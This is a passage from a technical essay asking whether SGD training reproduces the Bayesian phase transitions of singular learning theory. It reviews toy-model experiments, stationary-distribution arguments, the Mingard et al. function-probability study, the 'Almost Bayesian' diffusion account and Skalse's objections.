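
### Could the hypothesis have failed?

Training usually lowers the loss, so a transition lacks an antecedent mainly when λ also falls. The practical test is therefore whether λ rises when the loss drops.

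If we order this network's 18 families of critical points from highest to lowest loss, the estimated λ rises at every step but two. In 151 of the 153 possible pairs, the family with lower loss has the higher estimate. Almost any jump SGD made between these critical points would therefore have raised the estimated λ, as long as it lowered the loss. The pattern of falling loss and rising λ mostly reflects this set of critical points, in which better reconstruction requires more precise weights. We can learn little from it about why SGD moves to one rather than another.

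Chen and colleagues also apply a sharper test from the previous section, that each successive transition lowers the loss by less per unit of added λ. All three sequences with more than one step pass, but one of them, the fourth sequence, passes only narrowly. Its loss falls by about 0.0292 per unit of added λ in the step from a square with one dead corner to a square with none, and by about 0.0286 in the next step, to the 5-gon. The difference is much smaller than the error in the estimates.

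Two of the observed transitions remain unresolved even on the weaker test. Both go from a square with three dead corners to a square with two, but they differ in their numbers of positive biases. The estimated λ rises from 1.9 to 2.1 in one and from 1.6 to 1.7 in the other, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.0. Taking these estimates at face value and adding the prior terms puts the crossings near n = 23 and n = 14. However, a formula for large samples is unreliable when there are about as many examples as parameters, and Chen and colleagues call the analysis of these two transitions inconclusive.

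Whether an antecedent exists also depends on the prior, and SGD has no prior. Halving the standard deviation of the Gaussian prior quadruples the constant in the 5-gon to 6-gon calculation and moves the crossing from 601 to about 1,040 samples, but it doesn't change the SGD runs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that a different prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition. Testing the hypothesis would therefore require fixing the prior in advance, and preferably also a range of sample sizes in which the antecedent must occur.

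### Later tests

A proper test in a second network would require sampling the posterior at many dataset sizes and sorting training runs into the same phases. This is hard to do in larger networks. Chen and colleagues could sort their samples because they already knew what the phases looked like, and their sampler began to fail at 4,000 examples even with only 18 parameters. Later studies have mostly repeated the training part of the experiment.

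Neubauer and Assis, in *toy models of superposition 2*, reproduced the original results and then trained networks of the same size on inputs with more than one active feature. They used 200 seeds for each setting. Again the networks clustered at particular loss levels, and solutions with lower loss tended to have higher estimated λ. They trained on all 1,024 examples at every step, so there was no batch noise. The plateaus and the link between loss and λ therefore do not depend on the randomness of SGD.

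Training from noisy squares also seldom reached a 6-gon, even with sparse inputs, for which the 6-gon is the best solution. Many networks stayed at a square or kept dead features. In a few trial runs with a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.005, 6-gons appeared more often. The posterior does not depend on the learning rate, so this is a direct sign that something outside the Bayesian theory affects which transitions occur.

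Neubauer and Assis mention a best 6-gon, with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1, that Chen and colleagues did not classify. It reconstructs any single feature perfectly in the later study, where every active feature has size exactly 1. With the varying sizes that Chen and colleagues used, its loss would be about 0.083, well above the 0.048 of their own 6-gon, so it does not undermine their experiment.

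Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to add the missing prediction about timing. The idea comes from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the height of an energy barrier. He trained 60 toy models and compared the time between transitions with the change in free energy. The result was inconclusive, because the fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting transitions and downwards with a simpler one. The analogy is also imperfect, because he used the difference in free energy between start and finish rather than the height of the barrier. He lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work.

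*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) trained a toy model of the same size with Adam, a common variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The main transition came at about step 250 of 20,000. The estimated λ detected it, as did several measures of how flat the loss is that need less computation. This supports the use of λ to detect transitions under a different optimizer. The experiment compared values before and after the transition but did not test for an antecedent in the posterior.

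*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It proves a version of the free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, replaces the loss. In its experiments, a network with 15 convolutional layers learns to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner. In the first phase of training, the mouse moves up or left at random. In the second, it heads for the corner and picks up the cheese if it lies on the way. In the third, it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. Across 25 trained networks, the average estimated λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second, and 329 in the third.

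Those jumps are far larger than the ones in the toy model, and they appear in a network whose phases nobody had worked out from an exact formula. They are better evidence that λ rises as training moves through its stages in more than one kind of system. Within the last phase, however, the estimated λ gradually fell in every run while the behaviour of the mouse hardly changed. This fall is consistent with the Bayesian preference for lower λ at equal loss, but it is a slow drift within one phase, and the antecedent hypothesis concerns only moves between phases.

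The reinforcement learning study did not measure how its posterior changes with sample size, so it leaves open whether any of the mouse's transitions has a Bayesian antecedent.

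## Can training time stand in for sample size?

Reading "as n grows" as "as training proceeds" is the simplest way to get a timing prediction from the Bayesian theory, but taken literally it fails even in the toy model. In the first runs by Chen and colleagues, 225,000 steps with batches of 20 presented examples 4.5 million times, but the dataset stayed at 1,000 examples, so the posterior was the one for n = 1,000 throughout training.

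If we count every presentation as a new example, the posterior would switch from the square to the 5-gon at about step 19, since the formula puts that switch near n = 380, and from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about step 30, after a little over 600 examples. With a learning rate of 0.005, the parameters have hardly moved by then. Counting only distinct examples doesn't work either, because n reaches 1,000 at step 50, the end of the first pass, and stays there for the other 224,950 steps, so every later transition happens at constant n.

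Repeated examples also carry less information than fresh ones. If we apply Bayes' rule to all 4.5 million presentations as though they were independent, we get the tempered posterior for the original 1,000 examples with an inverse temperature of 4,500. This posterior concentrates on whatever fits those 1,000 examples best. Fresh examples would improve the estimate of the loss. Suppose the difference in loss between two phases has a standard deviation of 0.14 across examples. Its average over 1,000 examples is uncertain by about 0.004, however often the examples repeat. With 4.5 million fresh examples, the uncertainty would be about 0.00007.

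Like Murfet, most researchers who apply the theory to training acknowledge that this step is missing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) treats Bayesian learning as an analogy that guides how to divide training into stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* calls the link to stages in SGD training conjectural.

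*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* goes further and declines "to identify sample size with training time". It studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. The dataset is the same throughout, so a change in n cannot explain the delay. The paper uses the theory to rank the competing solutions and treats when training moves from one to another as a separate question about optimisation.

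### One pass through fresh data

The objection about repeated examples doesn't apply if training uses each example only once, as is often the case with large language models. After t steps with batches of B examples, the network has trained on n = Bt examples, so n grows with training time, although a gradient step is not a Bayesian update.

*Bayesian online learning in the one-pass regime* (2026) explains that in a Bayesian update, the posterior after one batch becomes the prior for the next. The update changes the weight of every parameter setting at once. In the two-well example from the section on Bayesian phase transitions, the right well has a loss lower by 0.01, so each new example multiplies the odds in favour of the best parameters on the right by about 1.01 on average. The posterior mass shifts to the right well without anything having to cross the barrier, whereas SGD in the left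 well would have to climb out.

Exact Bayesian updates are impractical for neural networks, so practical methods approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. A single Gaussian, for example, would track one basin of the loss and miss the phase transition to another, even though the method is Bayesian in form.

The learning rate also affects when SGD reaches a transition, but it doesn't change the posterior's critical sample size. When the learning rate is small and batch noise matters little, the path of SGD depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of examples the network uses before a given transition.

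Even in a model with no phases, whether training time can stand in for sample size depends on the learning rate. One such model estimates the mean of numbers with variance 1, using the loss ½(x − w)² and a standard Gaussian prior on w. The nth example moves the posterior mean 1/(n + 1) of the way to the new number. SGD makes the same moves if it starts at zero and its learning rate at step n is 1/(n + 1). With a constant learning rate of 0.005, the influence of old examples gradually fades, and after a million examples the SGD estimate is only about as accurate as a posterior mean based on 400.

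Theoretical work on larger problems also finds that the number of examples needed depends on the algorithm. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies targets that depend on a d-dimensional input only through its component along one hidden direction. With a truncated quadratic function of that component, gradient descent on the whole dataset starts to find the direction with a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD needs a number proportional to d log d. With an ordinary quadratic, using the whole dataset gives no such advantage. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that in related problems the learning rate can also change how the required number of examples grows with d. The posterior depends only on the model, prior and dataset, so it can't account for these differences.

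### A measured exchange rate

Training time might still be convertible to sample size. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversion and tests it on in-context learning, in which a transformer uses the earlier part of its input to predict what comes next, without changing its parameters.

In one task, each input is a sequence of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns. Training uses newly generated sequences, but the urns stay the same. A network can memorise the D urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the colour frequencies from the sequence alone, which also works for new urns. For intermediate values of D, networks first behave as if they are estimating the frequencies, and later in training as if they have memorised the urns.

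Wurgaft and colleagues model this as a contest between two hypotheses. After N training updates, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the loss that memorising saves, and ΔK is the extra complexity of memorising, which they estimate by compressing the code and data for each solution and raising the compressed size to a fitted power. The factor γN^(1−α) is the effective number of examples. They assume that a network uses its data less efficiently than an ideal Bayesian learner, so this factor grows more slowly than N. To derive it, they assume that the loss falls as a power of N with exponent α, add up the reduction over training, and divide by what a Bayesian learner would achieve in one update.

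If α were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many updates would provide only ten times as much evidence, and doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time to the switch.

They fitted three numbers (α, γ and the power applied to complexity) to 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the rest for testing. The model fit very well on three kinds of task, and in linear regression it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. It also predicted that the time to the switch would grow more than proportionally with D. This held in the urn task, except that the last two switches they observed departed from the predicted times.

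This is the best evidence that a Bayesian formula can describe the timing of a change in training. But Wurgaft and colleagues used training runs to measure how training time converts to sample size, and they say the constants depend on the task and on how the network learns. Lowering the learning rate during training made the networks follow the Bayesian prediction more closely, at least at first, so the conversion partly describes the optimiser. The formula also differs from the one in singular learning theory. Its posterior covers two known solutions rather than all parameter settings, and its complexity penalty stays fixed during training, while singular learning theory's penalty, λ log n, grows with n.

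Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, apply the singular-learning formula to the linear regression task, but only qualitatively. They expect networks to move from the simple general solution to the complex memorising one, and to move later when there are more tasks. They attribute this to an unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection" that resembles the Bayesian one, and they don't say how to convert sample size n into training steps.

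For intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks behave as expected. With 362 tasks or more, they reach the general solution and stay there until training ends. The Bayesian formula implies that they should eventually leave it, since memorising always has a slightly lower loss. Carroll and colleagues suggest several explanations, including too little training, too small a network, and a real difference between training and Bayesian learning. Results from Wurgaft and colleagues lend some support to the first. In their urn task, networks with many urns were still drifting slowly towards memorisation, and the predicted waiting time becomes extremely long as the two solutions become more similar.

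### Falling loss as a finer threshold

Another approach measures training progress by the loss instead of the number of steps. In the free energy formula, increasing the sample size n acts like lowering the threshold ε in the volume V(ε), with ε of order 1/n. Training also lowers the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, so one could match a network with excess loss ε to a posterior with n of order 1/ε. In his interview with Filan, Murfet gives a more precise relation for Bayesian learning, in which the error on new data exceeds its minimum by about λ/n at large n.

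*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), an informal commentary, similarly suggests that either early stopping or gradient noise could make a network behave as though it had fewer parameters. Stopping early leaves many parameter settings that are equally good at the accuracy reached so far, and gradient noise hides small differences in loss even in a long run.

The idea works in the example of estimating a mean. With a constant learning rate of 0.005, the excess loss levels off at an average of about 0.00125. Here λ is 1/2, so setting λ/n equal to 0.00125 gives n = 400, and the estimate is about as accurate as an average of 400 samples.

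Training time fails as a substitute for sample size when the function is abx and the target is zero. From the same starting point as before, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 brings the loss below one millionth in about 1,800 steps. That training time corresponds to a sample size of about n = 1,000,000, at which 39% of the posterior lies in the small box around the crossing point, but the network's parameters have stopped well outside the box. Gradient descent can reach a low loss without reaching the part of the low-loss region that contains most of its volume.

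How fast n grows with training time also depends on the shape of the valley. Without noise, gradient descent at this learning rate takes about 115 steps for each tenfold fall in the loss (w − 1)². For the loss x⁴, each further tenfold fall multiplies the total time by about 3.2. On a plateau, n depends on which minimum we measure the excess loss from. A network at the 5-gon has a loss 0.0206 above that of the 6-gon, so n stays near 49 for as long as the network remains there. If we measure from the 5-gon's own loss instead, the excess approaches zero and n goes to infinity.

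The threshold is still useful for measuring geometry. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines a learning coefficient at a finite loss scale,

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε,

in place of the limit as ε goes to zero. This describes how much room there is around a network at the accuracy it has actually reached. But the paper leaves open how to choose ε, and the definition contains no rule for how a network moves.

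### How to test the link

A proper test would vary sample size and training time separately, using a small network whose phases are known and a prior fixed in advance. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can build the same prior into training. For a standard Gaussian prior and a sample size of n, the matching penalty on the average loss is the squared length of the parameter vector divided by 2n, so it has to shrink as n grows.

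The experimenters would draw several datasets at each of many sample sizes n and train many networks on each dataset, from random starting points, until the networks converge. They would also sample the posterior for each dataset and compare each phase's share of the trained networks with its share of the posterior. With 400 independent runs, a share of one half has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Deciding when a run has converged needs care, because most of the first runs by Chen and colleagues never left their starting plateau.

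Researchers would also follow individual runs at a fixed sample size n and record when each transition happens. They would do the same in single-pass training and count the examples used. If training time can stand in for sample size, a conversion between the two that is fitted to some transitions should predict when the others happen. It should also hold without refitting when the learning rate or batch size changes.

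Several studies have done parts of this. Chen and colleagues varied n for the posterior but not for SGD. Wurgaft and colleagues followed training with many different numbers of tasks and tested their conversion on held-out combinations, but did not sample a posterior over parameters. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) cites 2020 experiments by Mingard and colleagues as evidence of some relationship between SGD and Bayesian sampling. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that nobody had yet connected the end points of SGD to the posterior closely enough to apply the theory's generalisation results to ordinary test error.

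Filling this gap in the toy model would take fairly little compute. Training 400 networks at each of ten sample sizes between 300 and 1,500 would show whether 6-gons replace 5-gons among the end points of training at about the same sample size as in the posterior. None of the existing runs moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which gives some reason to doubt this, but networks with random starting points might reach the 6-gon by another route.

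## Does SGD settle into the Bayesian posterior?

When SGD runs with a fixed learning rate, batch noise usually keeps the parameters moving indefinitely, even after the loss has levelled off. Over a long enough run, the share of time they spend in each region may approach a fixed value. These shares form a stationary distribution over parameters. If this distribution matched the posterior, the theorems of singular learning theory would describe where training ends up, but not the path it takes.

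### The temperature of SGD

The argument that the two might match starts from Langevin dynamics. Imagine many copies of a network, each moving down the gradient with added Gaussian noise:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dW

Here dW is noise with unit variance per unit of time in every direction, and the temperature T sets its strength. Let p(w) be the density of copies at w. The gradient carries copies downhill, which gives a flow of −p∇L, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones, which gives a flow of −T∇p. The two flows cancel everywhere if

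p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T).

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL). Langevin dynamics at T = 1/n therefore samples the posterior, and at any other temperature it samples a tempered posterior. This holds whatever the shape of the loss near its minima, so it covers singular models too, but the density must have a finite integral. The integral is infinite for the function abx on an unbounded plane, because the valleys along the two axes never end. Adding weight decay or restricting the parameters to a bounded region makes it finite.

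To apply this to SGD, suppose that the gradients of individual examples vary independently in every direction, with variance 1. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to 1/B, and the update multiplies the gradient by η, so each step adds noise of variance η²/B. One step moves as far downhill as Langevin dynamics does in a time η, during which the Langevin noise has variance 2Tη. Setting the two variances equal gives

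T = η/(2B).

In *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026), Ozgul, Herman and colleagues use the same density with B = 1 and acknowledge that real SGD noise is not Gaussian with unit variance.

Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20 in their first training runs, which gives a T of 0.000125. A posterior for 8,000 examples has the same temperature, whatever the dataset's actual size. With their 1,000 examples, this corresponds to a tempered posterior with an inverse temperature of 8, and with a million examples the inverse temperature would be 0.008. A posterior narrows as data accumulate, but *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* points out that batch noise remains even with infinite data and training time.

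The effective sample size also depends on the real variance of the gradients. If that variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the effective sample size is 800,000 instead of 8,000. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the variance and B are both 1, so the formula gives 400, which matches the result there.

On this account, the learning rate plays the role of n. Lowering it from 0.005 to 0.0005 would raise the effective sample size from 8,000 to 80,000, so a Bayesian phase transition could happen during training on a fixed dataset when an engineer lowers the learning rate.

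For the toy model at an effective sample size of 8,000, the free energy formula puts the 6-gon more than 60 units below the 5-gon, with or without the disputed factor of one half in the loss. A network that had settled into the posterior would therefore almost never be at a 5-gon. But some runs ended in the 5-gon family and none reached a 6-gon, so those runs had not settled. This is unsurprising, because the time needed to cross a barrier at a fixed learning rate grows exponentially as the learning rate falls.

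### What the shape of the noise changes

Real gradient noise does not have the same strength in every direction. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens when it doesn't. They make four assumptions:

- The batch noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C is the same throughout the region that the parameters visit.
- The steps are small enough to treat time as continuous.
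- The loss is a quadratic bowl, with positive curvature in every direction.

Under these assumptions the stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. Its covariance Σ satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B) C,

where H is the matrix of curvatures. If H and C have the same axes, the variance along an axis with curvature h and noise variance c is ηc/(2Bh). The posterior variance along that axis is 1/(nh). One learning rate can make these equal in every direction only if c is the same in every direction.

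For a model trained on log loss, theory instead suggests that SGD has the same variance, η/(2B), in every direction if the model contains the true distribution. In that case, C equals H at the true parameters, because both equal the Fisher information matrix, so the curvature cancels. The table compares standard deviations for two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, for 1,000 examples and batches of 20. Each SGD column uses the learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior.

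| Curvature | Posterior | SGD, equal noise in both directions | SGD, noise proportional to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.044 |

In the last column, SGD spreads 1.4 times as far as the posterior in the steep direction but only a seventh as far in the flat one, so no single temperature describes both. This matters for singular learning theory because the theory's predictions depend on how widely the posterior spreads in flat directions.

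Mandt and colleagues also show that, still under the four assumptions, SGD samples the exact posterior if the step in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise there. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh had proposed another remedy in 2011, which adds Gaussian noise to each step and gradually reduces the learning rate, so that the added noise comes to dominate the batch noise. Ordinary training uses neither remedy. Most engineers do use momentum, but in Mandt and colleagues' theory it rescales the stationary covariance without changing its shape.

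In their tests on linear regression, the measured covariance of SGD closely matched the predicted one. But a move from one phase to another is part of the search that takes place before the parameters are near an optimum. They say that the assumptions often fail in this early part of training, and that little can be said about it in general.

### Degenerate minima

At a degenerate minimum, some curvatures are zero, so the Gaussian formula, which divides by h, fails. An online tutorial, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, compares a regular and a singular model with 200 data points each. The regular model estimates the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and its SGD cloud closely matches the posterior. The tutorial takes this match as confirmation that C ≈ H leads to the density exp(−L/T). That step is wrong, because C = H gives a round cloud. The error is hard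 to see in this example because the two curvatures, for the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation, are 1 and 2, so a round cloud is off by a factor of only 1.4 in one direction.

The singular model is a mixture of two Gaussians, with an unknown mixing weight a and an unknown second mean b. The Gaussian theory puts the centre of the SGD cloud at the best fit, a = 0.49 and b = 0.14. The actual average was a = 0.31 and b = 0.20, much closer to the posterior mean of 0.34 and 0.24. The tutorial reports that the predicted variances are about ten times too large, but its formula leaves out the learning rate, which was 0.1. Including it gives predictions of 0.0004 and 0.0052, against measured values of 0.0005 and 0.0045. The predicted long axis of the cloud is about 60 degrees away from the real one, although part of this error may come from a shortcut in the formula, which requires H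 and C to have the same axes.

Noise that varies with position can also produce a stationary distribution unlike any tempered posterior. This happens with the earlier function abx when the correct answer is 0, the labels have errors of variance 1, and each step uses fresh examples. Each SGD update multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where g is the batch average of x times the prediction error. The label errors keep g from vanishing, so a² − b² shrinks towards zero, halving about every 550,000 steps at the learning rate and batch size used above. Meanwhile, the loss keeps ab near zero. The parameters therefore end at the crossing, a = b = 0, where every example's gradient is zero, so they stay there.

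Langevin dynamics at the matching temperature, with both parameters confined to between −1 and 1, would spend only about 13% of its time in the box around the crossing where both lie between −0.1 and 0.1. SGD eventually spends all of its time in that box. It favours the most degenerate point even more strongly than the posterior does, but it does so because its noise vanishes there, whereas the posterior favours that point because of the volume nearby. Finding SGD at a degenerate point is therefore weak evidence that it samples a posterior.

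### Circulation and large steps

The distribution of the parameters can stay constant while the parameters themselves keep circulating. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one parameter and 4 in another, and the noise always pushes both by the same amount. Each push moves the parameters along the diagonal, but the parameter with curvature 4 returns faster, so on average they come back by a different route. In the long run the two parameters have a correlation of 0.8, whereas under the density exp(−L/T) they would be uncorrelated.

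Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) argue in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* that deep networks behave this way. They prove that SGD minimises an average potential plus an entropy term, and that this potential generally differs from the loss used to compute the gradients. They also report that the rank of the noise covariance can be as low as 1% of its dimension, so the noise acts directly in only a small fraction of directions. If they are right, a version of Bayesian inference may still describe SGD, but with a different loss and therefore different phases and learning coefficients.

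The last assumption to check is that steps are small. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh and adds noise. The stationary variance is then larger than the small-step formula gives, by a factor of

1/(1 − ηh/2).

At a learning rate of 0.005, the excess variance is 0.25% for a curvature of 1, 100% for a curvature of 200, and infinite at 400. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive equations for the mean and covariance of SGD that include this instability, which the usual continuous-time approximations omit. Differences in curvature between batches lower the curvature at which the variance becomes infinite. Schmid and Murray note that networks trained with gradient descent typically operate close to this threshold, so the correction can be large in the directions of highest curvature.

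### Do trained networks compute the functions that the posterior favours?

SGD could fail to match the posterior over parameters and still find each function with about the same probability as the posterior does. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd from 10,000 training images. They defined a function as one way of labelling 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained a million networks from random starting points, stopped each when it first classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

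For the Bayesian posterior, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a randomly initialised network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. With squared-error loss, they could draw a million samples from the process's posterior and count functions in the same way.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. For the common functions they usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function that fits the training data is only about 10⁻³⁰. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test errors were 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for other optimisers, for convolutional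 and recurrent networks, and for clothing images, film reviews and radar data.

A factor of ten would not move a typical phase transition very far. In the earlier example, where the transition is near n = 1,457, multiplying the odds between the phases by ten in favour of the old one moves the crossing to about 1,720. If SGD matched the posterior odds between phases to within a factor of ten, the end points of training would show Bayesian transitions at roughly the right sample sizes.

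However, the experiment does not test phases. With squared-error loss, the posterior of a Gaussian process over the network's outputs is a single Gaussian. It has one peak at every sample size, so it cannot have two separate phases that exchange probability. Counting functions also combines all the parameter settings that label the 100 images the same way, even when the networks work differently inside. With cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues had to estimate the Bayesian probabilities with a further approximation, which they consider less accurate. They cite other researchers who sampled finite-width Bayesian networks by Monte Carlo and found larger differences from SGD.

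The match also weakened when one function was less dominant. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, and the Gaussian process 5.8%. This case matters more for phase transitions because, by definition, the competing phases have similar probabilities near a Bayesian phase transition.

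Training settings that do not enter the posterior had smaller effects. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Multiplying the learning rate by four at the larger batch size lowered it to 2.14%. Both changes are in the direction expected if the ratio of learning rate to batch size acted as a temperature. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches reduced the test error, so temperature alone does not explain these results.

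The agreement probably does not come from settling into a stationary distribution, because each run stopped as soon as it fitted the training data. Mingard and colleagues suggest that training can reach a function from more starting points if that function occupies more of the parameter space. When volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, even a rough relationship produces a strong correlation. Mingard and colleagues also warn that analogies with statistical mechanics may hold only on prohibitively long time scales.

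### Diffusion through a porous medium

Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker try to connect SGD's long-run behaviour to the local learning coefficient itself. In *Almost Bayesian*, they compare a network moving through a region of low loss to a particle seeping through porous rock. The low-loss parameters are the pores, and λ measures how their volume scales. Ordinary Brownian motion travels a distance proportional to the square root of time. In a porous medium, dead ends and narrow passages slow the particle, and the distance follows

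R(t) ∝ t^(1/d_walk), with d_walk greater than 2.

They then borrow a relation from physics,

d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

The spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly the moving particle fills the volume open to it. To get an effective diffusion coefficient, they choose a length ξ over which to average the fine detail. Covering that length takes a time proportional to ξ^(d_walk), and a diffusion coefficient is a squared length divided by a time, so

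D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

Where D_ξ is constant, the stationary density has the same form as for Langevin dynamics, with D_ξ in place of the temperature:

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D_ξ),

where γ is the strength of the pull down the gradient. For γ = 1 and m training examples, raising this density to the power mD_ξ gives the likelihood of the data, and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD samples a tempered posterior, with a temperature that depends on how accessible the region is.

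The weakest step is replacing direction-dependent noise with a single number. Their proof shows that the noise covariance comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix when the learning rate is small enough or the batch is large enough. But this happens because all the noise shrinks towards zero. If the variances in two directions are 1 and 0.01, multiplying both by 0.001 makes their difference tiny, but one is still a hundred times the other. Small learning rates therefore don't remove the mismatch in the table above.

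Their measurements of movement support slow diffusion better than they support the link to λ. In three small language models and three image models, a power law explained 98% or more of the variance in how far the weights moved. However, they calculated d_s from that same movement and the estimated λ, so their prediction that d_s cannot exceed λ is equivalent to predicting that the distance grows no faster than the square root of time. The weights of ResNet18, one of the image models, were hardly moving. The fitted exponent was 0.004, so doubling the number of steps would increase the distance by about 0.3%.

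Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested SGD against the posterior on 512 points from the "two moons" dataset, two interleaved half-circles that a classifier has to tell apart. They trained 500 networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, using batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01 for 200 passes through the data. They discarded runs that had not converged, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share under SGD with its share under a posterior approximated by Langevin sampling. SGD put more weight on one cluster. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.009. For two clusters, that is about the difference between a 50–50 and a 43–57 split.

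This is a close match, but ξ was chosen by looking at how well the theoretical distribution fitted the SGD results. The formula for D_ξ leaves out constants of proportionality, so the fitted ξ has to make up for them. If the formula is taken literally, ξ = 0.5 and γ = 1 give a D_ξ above 1, which is the temperature of a posterior based on less than one example. A stronger test would fit ξ on one dataset or learning rate and use it to predict the clusters for another.

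The Langevin chains also started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest estimated λ. The comparison could therefore easily miss regions of the posterior that SGD never reaches, and according to the theory, such regions are the reason SGD differs from the posterior.

The main limitation for phase transitions is that D_ξ must be constant. This requires λ to be roughly constant across the region, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect away from phase transitions. Their law describes how SGD spreads out within one phase, but it does not give the relative probabilities of two phases with different λ, which change in a Bayesian phase transition. In their grokking experiments with small batches, the network's weights and the estimated λ sometimes jumped together, and they say the equation would need an additional term to cover such jumps. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Almost Bayesian*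 limits the result to ordinary SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists".

### Would matching the posterior be enough?

Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2021 experiments with Mingard and colleagues, accepts that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling but doubts that singular learning theory explains what networks learn. He objects that a function with a low λ need not be simple, because λ depends on how the parameters encode functions, and the general theorems allow any encoding.

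His example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Skalse argues that a model given the single data point x = 1, y = 1 prefers f(x) = x⁴ to the natural guess, the constant function f(x) = 1. On this argument, x⁴ has the lowest λ because it leaves more of the other parameters free to vary.

The preference for x⁴ is real, but it comes from the prior rather than from λ. With one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and changing θ₁ always changes that sum, so every solution has λ = 1/2. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 whether the true function is x⁴ or 1, and only the multiplicity differs (11 for x⁴ and 7 for 1). Under a standard Gaussian prior, the constant term, which is a product of five parameters, typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. It is therefore rarely close to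 1, while θ₁ often is. This strengthens Skalse's broader point that the map from parameters to functions can decide the outcome while λ stays the same.

Murfet largely agreed with Skalse about generalisation. He said the theory shows how models with many redundant parameters can generalise, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He saw its main value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there. Murfet thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning was probably larger than Skalse did.

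Skalse also objects that the theorems assume an analytic loss, while networks of rectified linear units have losses with kinks. For the loss min(|x|, |y|), the low-loss region is again a cross, but the posterior does not concentrate near the crossing as n grows. On the square from −1 to 1, a box with sides of 0.2 around the crossing holds about 10% of the posterior at n = 1,000 and still about 10% at n = 1,000,000. For the smooth loss a²b²/2, the share at a million examples was 39%. On the kinked loss, a Langevin process that sampled the posterior perfectly would therefore spend most of its time away from the most singular point.

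Another critic of Skalse's argument pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their training examples although a general solution exists. The critic thought this made no sense unless SGD and Bayesian sampling are very different. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so SGD should find it occasionally. He asked whether SGD finds it much more often than the posterior predicts.

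## How do degenerate regions change the path and pace of noisy training?

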